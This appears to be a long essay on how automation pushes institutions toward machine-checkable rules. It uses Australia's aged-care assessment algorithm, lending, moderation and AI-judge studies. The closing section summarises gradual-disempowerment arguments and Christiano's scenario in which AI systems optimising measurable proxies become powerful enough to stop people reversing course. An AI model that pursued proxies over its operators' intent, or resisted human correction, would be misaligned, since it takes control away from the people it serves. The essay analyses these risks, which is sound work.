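Support at Home, which helps older Australians stay in their own homes, has eight classes of ongoing funding, each with a quarterly budget, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026). To place someone in a class, an assessor fills in a long digital questionnaire called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). According to the department's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6*, the assessor can record up to ten health conditions and answers questions with fixed options, such as whether the person gets to places beyond walking distance without help, with some help or not at all. Some answers open further questions. The tool also includes 11 standard clinical tests, which assessors use where relevant.

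The interview can take three hours if someone has complex needs, and about 24% of assessments take place by phone. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports these figures from a 2026 Senate hearing. Assessors can also type notes into free-text boxes. Officials told the senators that the notes help assessors write a support plan but that the algorithm doesn't use them. Suppose two women answer every fixed question the same way, but one mentions that the neighbour who cooks for her is moving away. If only a text box records this, both women get the same class.

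Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the calculation. The first covers what the person can do, and the second how well their current help meets their needs. The third adds "compounding factors", which make someone's case more complicated than those of other people with the same abilities and help. The Aged Care Rules 2025, the regulations under Australia's new Aged Care Act, set out the first two layers. The third uses regression equations, as traditional credit scores do, and the Rules don't include them.

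An *assessment delegate*, who has the legal authority to decide, then approves the class. At the hearing, Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if the class couldn't change. An official replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. A human decides whether the answers describe the person accurately, and the answers then determine the funding.

### How the override disappeared

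Developers began work on the tool in 2020. Assessors could override it in a small 2022 trial, in which actors played the older people. Assessors began using the tool in July 2024, before Support at Home existed. Liao writes in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance for Support at Home promised assessors an override, but the government removed it before the programme started. The Weekly Source (2026) calls this a last-minute change that shocked the sector. But The Medical Republic reports that the Senate committee heard the government had made the decision in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. Both accounts could be right if the government waited to tell assessors about its decision.

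In a message dated 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began, the department told assessors they could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care. They could not override it to move someone from, say, class 3 to class 4. The accompanying talking points gave a legal reason, that section 81-10 of the Rules prescribes the criteria for each class and does not allow a different class. They also gave a policy reason, "consistent and equitable outcomes".

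The department withheld the legal advice. But even if the advice was correct, it explains only why assessors had to obey the Rules. The government wrote the Rules, so it must have made the calculation binding for the policy reason. This is drift through rewriting the text, because the law now defines each class by criteria that the software calculates. The released papers don't show that the government chose those criteria to suit the software.

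No one had clearly established that the tool could work without a human decision-maker. The consultants Taylor Fry reviewed data from a live trial in 2023, which covered 22,002 assessments. They mainly assessed whether the data could support a system that ran alongside human funding decisions, and wrote that removing the human decision-maker was outside their scope. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a while without letting it determine funding. Fewer than 3% of participants, or under about 660 people, took the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because few met the conditions for taking them. That is a small sample for learning how those problems affect the need for care.

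### Reviews and the government's defence

According to Liao, the department received 989 requests to review decisions between November 2025 and early June 2026, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. It had finalised 606 of the 989. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, applicants withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. (These figures leave 65 finalised requests unexplained.) Of the 224 decisions that reviewers upheld, changed or set aside, they changed or set aside 59%.

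That doesn't mean 59% of all classifications are wrong, since people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and see it through. Few people ask for one. The minister expects about half a million assessments this year, and at the pace of those first seven months, the department would get about 1,700 review requests a year, or one for every 300 assessments. The person or their registered supporter has to apply in writing within 28 days, which is hard for someone who is frail and has nobody to help.

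The Weekly Source also quotes a manager at Flexi Care, a provider in Queensland, who wrote that 37% of the company's requests for higher levels of care now failed, compared with virtually none before November. This is one company's experience, and an approval rate near 100% could also mean that the old system hardly checked requests.

The government makes that argument about the old system in general. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the Senate hearing that people with similar needs had received very different funding depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, about 20 to 25% of approvals were for the highest of the four old funding levels, but the share reached 60% in some jurisdictions. Differences in health could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Pugh also said that the old programme had built up A$4 billion in unspent funds, partly because some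 people got more than they needed. The unspent money is weaker evidence, because some people may have been unable to find a care worker.

The aged care minister, Sam Rae, says in The Weekly Times' *Minister defends algorithm as watchdog finds unfair outcomes* (2026) that the median wait for an assessment has fallen to under a month, from as long as 10 months. This compares a typical wait now with an extreme one before. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* gives an average of 53.5 days in October 2025, excluding assessments in hospital. In any case, an assessor who has already spent three hours on an interview could change a class in a few minutes, so shorter waits don't depend on forbidding such changes.

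### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, announced an inquiry in April 2026. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), two commissioners supported the inquiry and called for effective human oversight. The Ombudsman published the results on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the main finding was that the department had administered the system unreasonably. The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt. The first was to publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, explain them in plain language and offer a route to review. The second called for a body to audit such decisions.

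A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. The Ombudsman said it was a "technological black box" unless the department disclosed more. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman wasn't yet sure that outside experts could use that information to reproduce anyone's result.

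The Ombudsman did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or estimate how often they were wrong. The department pointed to the 2023 trial and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. An expert warned in Aged Care Insite that each of the 11 clinical tests has its own error rate, and that no studies show how well the combined assessment predicts which services people use or how they fare. If each test gave a wrong reading 5% of the time, independently of the others, someone who took three would have a 14% chance of at least one wrong reading, though it is unknown how often that would put them in the wrong class.

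An independent review should report in the first half of 2027. The government has accepted six of the Ombudsman's ten recommendations. It did not adopt the most important one, a law letting delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests.

It has offered narrower remedies. On 3 June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, a fatal illness that can progress quickly, after the tool had repeatedly given urgent cases too low a priority. In mid-2026 it added a route for complex cases in which assessors can change the answers they entered, though the algorithm still sets the class. In October parliament went further, allowing a delegate from 11 January 2027 to accept an assessor's advice that the tool can't properly assess someone with complex conditions, and to use another, "clinically informed" method.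 Rae said this escalation was "importantly different" from an override. The opposition senator Anne Ruston had introduced a bill that would let qualified assessors change any result they thought clinically wrong.

### What an override records

An override corrects one person's result and leaves a record of the facts of the case and that an experienced assessor thought the rule had failed. The tool already asks assessors to give a reason for each override. If the department collected those reasons, it could see which kinds of people the algorithm served badly.

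In a hypothetical set of 10,000 assessments, the tool puts 600 people in the wrong class, 120 of whom have the same disease. Assessors notice and override 400 of these errors, including 80 for people with the disease. They also override 100 correct results. An analyst who sorts the 500 overrides by diagnosis will soon notice the 80. If assessors could not override results, and people requested one review for every 300 assessments, the analyst would have 33 cases. Even if the tool had been wrong in all 33, only about seven would involve the disease, too few to stand out clearly.

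Appeals also mostly reveal errors in one direction, because people complain when they get too little care but hardly anyone asks the government for less. If half of the 600 errors were too generous, the department would learn almost nothing about those 300 from reviews. Assessors might also be reluctant to reduce people's funding, but they would have no money at stake.

The released papers treat overrides mainly as a matter of compliance. From 1 November, the department planned to monitor overrides and raise any that broke the guidance with the assessors' employers, as part of contract management. It promised a "supportive and educational" approach. It also said it would monitor the algorithm's outcomes and welcomed feedback, so it still had some sources of information. But when senators asked how often delegates had challenged the algorithm's result, officials couldn't answer.

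The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* raises another concern about letting assessors edit their answers, which is worrying even if the article is wrong. An assessor who thinks a man belongs in class 5 could change "with some help" to "completely unable" until the tool assigns that class. The man would get suitable care, but the record would overstate his disability and the algorithm would appear to have been right. If the department later uses such records to update the algorithm, the update will rely on false answers. An honest correction of a mistake would look the same in the data. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that the department already attributes wrong results to what assessors enter, and edited answers would seem to confirm this.

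The pathway for motor neurone disease shows that an institution can learn about errors in other ways. The pathway took seven months, and by then politicians and the press were putting pressure on the government. People whose condition has no well-known name or organised charity may wait longer.

### Refused borrowers and unseen posts

Lenders have a similar problem because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, gave the problem its name. A lender's past decisions select which outcomes, or *labels*, it can use to judge its rule.

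Suppose 1,000 people apply and the lender approves the 700 who score above its cut-off. Seven of them default, so the lender sees a default rate of 1% and concludes that its rule works. Of the 300 it refused, perhaps 240 would have repaid, or perhaps 290. The lender's records would be identical either way, so it can't count the people it shouldn't have refused.

The lender could find out by lending to a random 30 of the 300. If 24 repay, the true share for the whole group is probably between about 63% and 90%. That range is wide, and the test would lose $54,000 at the gain and loss per loan in the earlier credit-score example. Overrides can supply some of the same information without a separate test. When a loan officer approves someone below the cut-off, the lender later sees whether that person repays. Loan officers don't choose these people at random, so the results may overstate or understate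 repayment in the rest of the refused group, but they are better than no results.

Errors are even harder to count in aged care, because even a generous experiment would not produce an outcome as definite as a missed payment. If a woman in class 3 has a fall, nobody can be sure that the extra help in class 4 would have prevented it.

In content moderation, a platform's *proactive rate* is the share of the posts it removed that software found before any user reported them. Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was 95% in late 2020. The rate leaves out posts that were never removed, so it can be high even when most violations go unseen. The table illustrates this with an invented platform where 1,000 posts break a rule.

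| Software finds | Users report | Proactive rate | Violating posts left up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 10 | 95% | 800 |
| 190 | 0 | 100% | 810 |
| 400 | 100 | 80% | 500 |

In the second row, users have given up reporting and the rate reaches 100%, although more violations stay up. In the third row, the platform removes two and a half times as many posts as in the first, but its rate is lower. A platform can measure violations better by having people check a random sample of everything users see, because it includes posts that neither software nor users flagged. Meta publishes such estimates, though it plans to use AI for some of the checking. If the AI that checks the sample fails to recognize the same violations as the AI that removes posts, the estimate will miss them too.

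### Do overrides improve decisions?

In the hypothetical example of 10,000 assessments, assessors were right in 400 of 500 overrides. Evidence from American courts is much less encouraging. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommends a decision based on each defendant's risk of misconduct, and the judge can override it.

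Researchers can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date, a problem known as selective labels. The courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random, which let the researchers estimate how the algorithm would have done if it had released the same share of defendants as each judge. About 90% of the judges did worse when they overrode the algorithm than it would have, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make better use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, while the weaker judges overreacted to striking events.

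If aged-care assessors resemble these judges, a general power to override would make decisions worse on average and less consistent. But assessors spend up to three hours with the person and have clinical training or supervision, so they may know more than the judges did about what the algorithm leaves out. In the lending experiment with the slider, discretion helped most where the model had little information. Nobody can tell which comparison fits aged care without a record of what assessors would have decided.

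Officials may also defer to software even when they are allowed to overrule it. Polish job centres used a questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the group, but the digital rights organisation Panoptykon found that they did so in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The questionnaire may have been very accurate, or staff may have been short of time or afraid of having to justify a change. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that such policies expect, and that the promise of a human check can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable.

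Staff don't always defer to the software. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had made the software display some wrong risk scores. Call screeners were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could see other information about the family, which gave them some basis for doubting the score.

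These findings count against giving every official an unrestricted override, but much less against recording disagreement. The department could ask assessors to enter the class they would choose before they see the tool's result, then have specialists review a random sample of the cases, including some where both agreed. The tool's result could still stand in the meantime, so funding would remain consistent. Assessors would have a little more work and the department would have to pay the specialists, but the department would learn how often the tool was wrong and which assessors had good judgement.

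### What keeps an altered rule in place

Once an institution has changed a rule to suit its software, the people who could apply the old one may lose the skill. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. Any loss of skill would have happened within months, but the study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

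Australia's assessors still interview people and use clinical tests, so they probably haven't lost much skill yet. But they no longer practise turning that information into a level of funding, and anyone who joined after November 2025 has never done it for Support at Home. In a few years the government could correctly argue that assessors lack the experience to override the tool.

Money already spent is another obstacle to changing a rule. British officials cited the cost of new software when they defended Universal Credit's monthly calculation, and American states made the same argument in court over Medicaid. In Australia, the 2025–26 budget provided A$53.2 million towards the digital systems for the new Aged Care Act, and in December 2024 the department signed five-year contracts worth A$1.5 billion with the organisations that carry out assessments. Those contracts pay mostly for people's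 work, which would still be needed if assessors could override the result. The software already has an override function, with a box for the reason, so restoring assessors' power to use it would take little new code. It would require a change in the law, and perhaps a larger care budget if assessors mostly moved people to higher levels of care.

People also adapt to whatever an institution measures. Colombia used a poverty score to decide which households qualified for social benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Camacho and Conover found that after local officials received the formula, an unusually large number of households scored just on the eligible side of the cut-off. Real poverty doesn't cluster at a cut-off, so someone was evidently adjusting the answers. Publishing more about the aged-care algorithm, as the Ombudsman proposes, risks similar manipulation,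 though secrecy would leave people unable to check their own results.

Adaptation can help a rule last, because people who have learned to meet it lose out if it changes, and their adjusted answers make the rule appear to fit. Adaptation can also discredit the rule, and Colombia eventually replaced its index. The evidence that people adapt is good, but the evidence that adaptation keeps rules in place is weaker than the evidence on cost.

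Despite these obstacles, Australia's Parliament created an exception to the rule less than a year after the override ended, following hundreds of review requests and months of press coverage. The exception covers people whose conditions are too complex for the tool, but only if an assessor recognises this and says so. Someone with ordinary needs who is placed in a slightly wrong class will still have to ask for a review.

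## Whether language models remove the pressure towards rigid rules

A language model could read the notes that Australia's aged-care algorithm ignores. If a note said that the neighbour who cooks for a woman was moving away, the model could consider that when judging how much help she needed. Institutions have replaced standards with thresholds partly because their software could apply only thresholds, so software that can read might let them stop making that replacement.

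### Software that can apply a standard

In the street-stall example, the city switched to the two-metre rule because software could check it cheaply. If a language model could judge for about the same price whether a stall "obstructs the pavement", using a map and photographs, the city would have no reason to adopt the rule or accept its mistakes. On this view, the pressure towards rigid rules came from a limitation of older software and should disappear with that limitation.

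People who write moderation policies have made a similar case. According to Tech Policy Press' *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*, a language model can follow a written policy, and drafters can test new wording immediately. The model can also cite the clause behind its decision, which human moderators often can't.

There is some evidence that language models' judgements of what is "reasonable" resemble people's. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2026) repeated three published experiments with models in place of people, collecting nearly 10,000 judgements. In one experiment, people had judged whether someone was negligent for not taking a precaution. Legal textbooks stress whether the precaution was worth its cost, but people's judgements depended much more on whether others usually took it. The models' judgements followed the same pattern, though many models gave cost more weight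 than people had. Arbel therefore cautions that models may identify which factors matter to people but misjudge how much each one matters. A court deciding whether a driver was careless enough to pay damages has to get both right.

### Rules by the millions

Keydar and colleagues argue that language models have already changed how rules work on Facebook. The company's written hate speech policy became more like a rule as it grew, but a language model enforces it more like a standard. Unlike a word filter, a language model can take into account the tone, the rest of the post and what the writer seems to intend, and it can flag a coded insult that the policy doesn't list. The company could train the model to follow the text literally, but the model would lose much of the sensitivity to context that made it worth using.

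The result, in their phrase, is "rules by the millions". A model might allow a slur when the writer applies it to herself, remove it when she applies it to a stranger, and allow it again when she quotes an insult she received. Each answer is like a narrow rule for one kind of case. Across billions of posts, the model in effect applies a vast number of such rules, which nobody wrote or can read. They are as finely tailored as the micro-directives that Casey and Niblett predicted, but a driver given a micro-directive would know the limit in advance, while a Facebook user finds out only when a post disappears.

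Keydar and colleagues think this arrangement loses some of the advantages of both rules and standards. People can no longer reliably predict from the text what will happen to their posts, and the model relies on statistical patterns where a good judge would weigh competing values. Regulators and Meta's Oversight Board also tend to miss the problem because they look mainly at the wording of policies. The EU's Digital Services Act covers enforcement as well as wording, but gives platforms little guidance on closing the gap between them.

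Their argument draws mainly on how language models work in general. One example is a simple prompt from online tutorials that asks a model to flag hate speech without defining it. A model given Meta's long policy has less room to supply its own definition, so the gap on Facebook may be smaller than this example suggests.

### AI judges

In experiments on legal decisions, however, models have followed the law more strictly than human judges. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges but not GPT-4o, which was strongly affected by precedent. Law students had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried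 several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges and tested rules against standards directly. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* describes the case as a car accident that hurt a passenger who was getting a lift from a friend. The researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether a rule or a standard determined which state's law applied. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the judges gave inconsistent answers and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes.

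However, the study counted any departure from the law as an error, even though a judge who departs from the expected answer under a standard may be using discretion the standard allows. GPT-5's perfect score shows that it can apply a standard consistently, but not that it weighed each case well. It may have treated the standard much like a rule.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar rigidity in three language models, across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions by the models, laypeople and legal professionals. People balanced the law against what seemed just. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking them to consider sympathy, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat less rigid. An institution that wants decisions to balance law and justice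 may therefore not get them by giving a model its rules.

Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones seem better at taking circumstances into account. For *JusticeAxis*, Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected real criminal cases from 18 countries and had lawyers write three judgments for each. One gave the court's actual decision, another applied the statute regardless of circumstances, and the third relied on grounds that the law or the evidence didn't support. The researchers compared each model's outcome with all three. The table converts their percentages into numbers of cases, out of 128.

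| Model | Closest to the court | Closest to the rigid judgment | Closest to the unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 120 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 116 | 7 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 115 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 108 | 15 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85 | 15 | 28 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70 | 19 | 39 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 44 | 26 | 58 |

The four commercial models came closest to the court in about 90% of their judgments. Of their 53 misses, 39 were too rigid. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, more often erred towards unsupported grounds. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, such as Gemini's seven rigid misses against five unsupported ones. The test measures agreement with courts, which can be too harsh or too lenient.

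These findings are compatible with what Keydar and colleagues describe. A language model is much more sensitive to context than a word filter, but on the evidence so far it is less likely than a judge to depart from the law for reasons of sympathy or fairness. The best models can apply standards well enough to weaken the old reason for replacing standards with rules. Whether institutions will keep their standards depends on what else made rules attractive.

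### Checking decisions against an answer key

An institution that relies on a model needs to know how often the model is wrong, which is easier to measure when the model applies a rule. Suppose a platform wants to remove humiliating posts, and a panel of experts finds 100 of them among 1,000 posts. A model that applies this standard disagrees with the panel on 100 of the 1,000 posts, so its accuracy in an audit is 90%.

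The platform could ban a list of insults instead. The list catches only 40 of the humiliating posts and removes 80 harmless ones, which the panel would count as 140 mistakes. But software can apply the list perfectly, so the list scores 100% on an audit that compares decisions with the written rule. A manager who has to report the audit score would be tempted to choose the list, even though it serves the purpose worse and the model understood the original standard.

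Researchers have already proposed changing rules so that models agree about them. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses an experiment in which several models applied the principles Anthropic wrote to guide its AI's behaviour. In 85% of the scenarios, the models disagreed about what benefits humanity. The experimenters suggested, as one remedy, making the principles less open to interpretation until the disagreement disappeared. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that reasonable people also disagree about such questions, so a rule that produces agreement may only hide a choice that somebody should have defended.

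Similar proposals come from work on other kinds of rules. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) found that models gave different verdicts when they applied a set of rules all at once than when they applied each rule separately. It proposes remedies including better prompts, more training and amending the rules, though none worked perfectly. *DRIP-R* (2026), which tests AI agents on ambiguous shop policies, describes a tool that breaks a policy into single obligations and flags any that are too vague or impossible to verify, so that the drafters can revise them. It also notes that other tests of AI agents mostly use short, clean policies written for the tests. A good score on those tests is therefore weak evidence of how a model would handle a real policy, and a company that wanted a similar score could get it by making its own policy just as short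 and clean.

These proposals and tools are good evidence that the pressure exists, but none of them shows an institution adopting a cruder rule because a model's answers were hard to score. Revising a policy can also help everyone. Willner has described running a post through several paraphrases of the same policy and sending it to the people who wrote the policy if the verdicts differ. As in OpenAI's procedure, the revision might clarify the policy or only suit it to the model.

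Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, worry that volunteers who write their online community's rules might reword a guideline because a model keeps misreading it, then reword it again when a new model misreads it differently. The community's norms would then depend partly on how the technology develops. The prediction is plausible, but they didn't measure this drift.

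### Consistency and explanations

Language models reduce the pressure to adopt rules for the sake of consistency, because one model can apply a standard to everyone. Katz and Zamir found far less variation in the models' decisions than in people's. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a study of AI in legal interpretation, also found that people disagreed with one another much more than models did, even when the models came from different companies.

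On some questions, though, the choice of model determines the answer. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models advised whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other side could be fully compensated. When the prompt didn't cast the model as a lawyer, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9% of the time. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) had nine leading models translate ten EU legal provisions into formal logic. They split about evenly on whether the EU's AI Act bans police from using a system that sorts people by race based on biometric data. Legal commentators disagree about this too, so a better model wouldn't necessarily settle it.

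An organisation that uses a single model would not see this variation until it replaced the model. If customers then complained that the answers had changed, managers might write a threshold into the policy to keep the results stable. This is a reason to expect some pressure towards rules to continue, but there is little direct evidence of it so far.

A more serious difficulty is that the fluent reason a model gives for a decision may not be what led to it, as Posner pointed out in his 2026 lecture. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, found signs of this in moderation. They gave eight AI systems 300 posts containing one of three slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed, and asked whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. Adding explicit definitions to the prompt changed the models' justifications more than their answers. A company could therefore clarify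 its policy and get explanations that matched the new wording, while many decisions stayed the same.

Judges may have unstated motives too, so a model's justification might satisfy a law that only requires a defensible one. It is harder to meet a duty to explain what actually produced a decision, which the EU's Court of Justice imposed in the Austrian phone-contract case. SCHUFA's later switch to 12 published criteria is the best real example of a duty to give reasons pushing an organisation towards a simpler rule, although SCHUFA calls the change voluntary. The old score didn't come from a language model, but a language model's reasoning would be at least as hard to explain.

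### Facts that nobody recorded

A language model can't apply a standard to facts it doesn't have. Even with a language model, Robodebt's designers would have had the same reason to average the yearly earnings totals they used, because the model couldn't have worked out fortnightly earnings from them.

Reclaimed slurs pose this problem because their meaning depends on who is speaking. In Chance and Chang's study, at least five people from the relevant community labelled each post, and they were asked to assume that its author belonged to the group. A platform often can't know whether that is true. None of the systems tested agreed reliably with the community's judgement, and all did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. The study used fairly old models, including GPT-4o, and newer ones may be better at picking up clues from the wording. But when a member of the group and an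 outsider post identical words, a model can't tell them apart from the text alone.

Written records can also lose facts that somebody did observe. Tu and colleagues built a system around Qwen3.8-27B that gathered evidence for each element of a crime before reaching a judgment. When they replaced the audio recordings with written descriptions, the system's average score fell from about 81% to 57%. That drop was more than twice the drop from removing any other part of the system. A tribunal that gave a model only a typed summary of a hearing might lose a good deal in the same way.

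Language models make more facts usable by letting software apply a standard to assessors' notes, photographs and recordings. Institutions therefore have less need for crude proxies when such material exists, and more reason to collect it. A platform could ask users for their ethnicity in order to judge slurs correctly, but many would reasonably refuse. Of the pressures towards rigid rules that remain when software understands language better, the evidence is strongest for missing facts, because they limit any decision-maker who has only the file.

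### Cruder text or unwritten judgement

Institutions can still drift toward simpler written rules, which make decisions easy to check and explain, but they can now also keep a vague or complicated text and use a model to interpret it. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library catalogue because a law required it to remove books that depicted "sex acts". The law's wording stayed the same, but ChatGPT's interpretation helped determine which books pupils could borrow. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "ambiguity collapse", where a model applies one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, without the argument people would otherwise have had.

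This is a change in practice, but it doesn't necessarily favour what is measurable, and the institution may not fully control it. Neumann and colleagues point out that a developer can give its model instructions that take priority over the platform's, so moderation could change without anyone at the platform editing the policy.

An observer could separate the two directions by running the old and new texts through both the old and new models on the same cases. The table shows invented results for two agencies that each reviewed 1,000 past applications.

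| | Refusals at agency A | Refusals at agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Old text, old model | 100 | 100 |
| New text, old model | 160 | 103 |
| Old text, new model | 104 | 158 |
| New text, new model | 163 | 162 |

Agency A refuses more people mainly because it rewrote its policy, and agency B mainly because it changed its model. The observer should also compare individual cases, since two versions may refuse different people even when they refuse the same number.

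A further test could show whether agency A's new text is cruder or only clearer. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) measures a policy's ambiguity by how much people with different outlooks would disagree about whether particular actions comply with it. It also uses a language model to invent scenarios that comply with one version of a policy and violate another. An observer could show such scenarios to people who know the policy's purpose and see whether they agree more about what the new text requires. If they do, the agency has clarified its policy as long as the results still suit the purpose, but has probably made it cruder if they think the agency now refuses the wrong people.

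Anyone can compare two published policies, but detecting unwritten judgement requires access to the model, its instructions and a set of real cases. The old model may also be unavailable. Many platforms relied on Perspective API, a tool for scoring abusive language, and its withdrawal will make past decisions hard to reproduce. An agency could avoid this by recording the outgoing model's answers to a fixed set of cases before switching models.

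## What the evidence means for the gradual disempowerment argument

An agency that records its old model's answers can see when its decisions change, and can change them back. According to the gradual disempowerment thesis, whole societies could lose the ability to reverse such changes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) states the thesis most fully. The thesis covers the economy, culture and the state, so drifting rules are at most a small part of it.

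### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and governments broadly, if very imperfectly, give people what they want. People maintain this partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people to do their work, and so have a reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than the deliberate acts, and that it is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

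A government that depends on taxes from its citizens has a reason to educate them. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and officials, who use discretion when they apply the law. States funded by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state that taxed AI companies' profits and used AI for policing and administration might be in a similar position.

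In the economy, workers spend their wages, so firms make what workers want. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and much of their influence over what firms produce. In culture, harmful ideologies used to be limited because the communities they ruined could no longer spread them. AI systems could keep spreading them whatever happened to the people.

None of this requires an AI that seeks power. A firm that insists on slow human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. Losses of human influence in one area can spread to others, for example when companies made rich by automation lobby against limits on it. Remedies in one area can also cause problems in another. If the state supported everyone who had lost their wages, people would depend on it for income just as it stopped depending on their taxes. In the milder outcome,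 people live comfortably but have little say in the future. In the worst one, they can't secure food or land, and humanity might die out.

Rules come into the argument in two places. Kulveit and colleagues say officials' discretion helps tie states to human needs because it softens laws that are rigid on paper. In their more extreme scenarios, they imagine AI systems drafting laws for "machine-compatibility over human understanding". They present this only as a possibility.

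### Getting what can be measured

*What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a related danger. It distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that are hard to measure. A campaign can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by testing many messages and keeping the ones that work. It is much harder to use trial and error to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows success. Similarly, a police force can reduce reported crime without preventing any crime.

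Machine learning widens the gap between what an institution wants and what it measures because it can try so many strategies. For example, a benefits office that wants to help claimants might measure its success by its backlog. If staff try four versions of the application form, the clearest one might cut the backlog by 10%. Software could try 10,000 versions and find one that cuts the backlog by 40% because the form is so tedious that many eligible people give up.

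People often notice this kind of failure. In the 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig used a computer to plan his diet, and its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods and tried again. But Dantzig planned to follow the diet himself, so he had good reason to check it. In the benefits office, the people who gave up are no longer in the backlog, so someone would have to look for them to discover the failure.

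Christiano expected people to keep building proxies for what they cared about, and the proxies to fail over time. Eventually, powerful optimisation of measurable goals would determine society's course, and human intentions would matter much less. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, he said people might be unable to undo this because the AI systems would together be much more powerful than humans. People would therefore have no alternative to the systems, which could stop anyone who tried to go back.

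Christiano described what failure might look like if people did not solve *intent alignment*, the problem of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. But in the 2019 discussion of the essay, he said his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

Drift towards machine-enforceable rules differs from the process Christiano described, because the rules themselves don't search for anything. But other people, or their software, can exploit gaps between a rule and its purpose, as happened with subprime mortgages and Colombia's poverty score. AI agents working for applicants or institutions would probably find more of these gaps, and faster.

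### From drifting rules to lost influence

An argument that leads from altered rules to a loss of human influence needs four premises:

1. Institutions that automate move their rules towards what software can measure.
2. What they lose is disproportionately human judgement and the interests it protected.
3. The losses accumulate because the ways of correcting them also weaken.
4. Competition or tight budgets prevent a return.

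The argument fails if any of its four premises is false. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four about a 24% chance. That figure applies only to this argument, not to gradual disempowerment as a whole, because people could still lose influence through falling wages or AI-made culture even if no rules changed.

### Have rules become more measurable?

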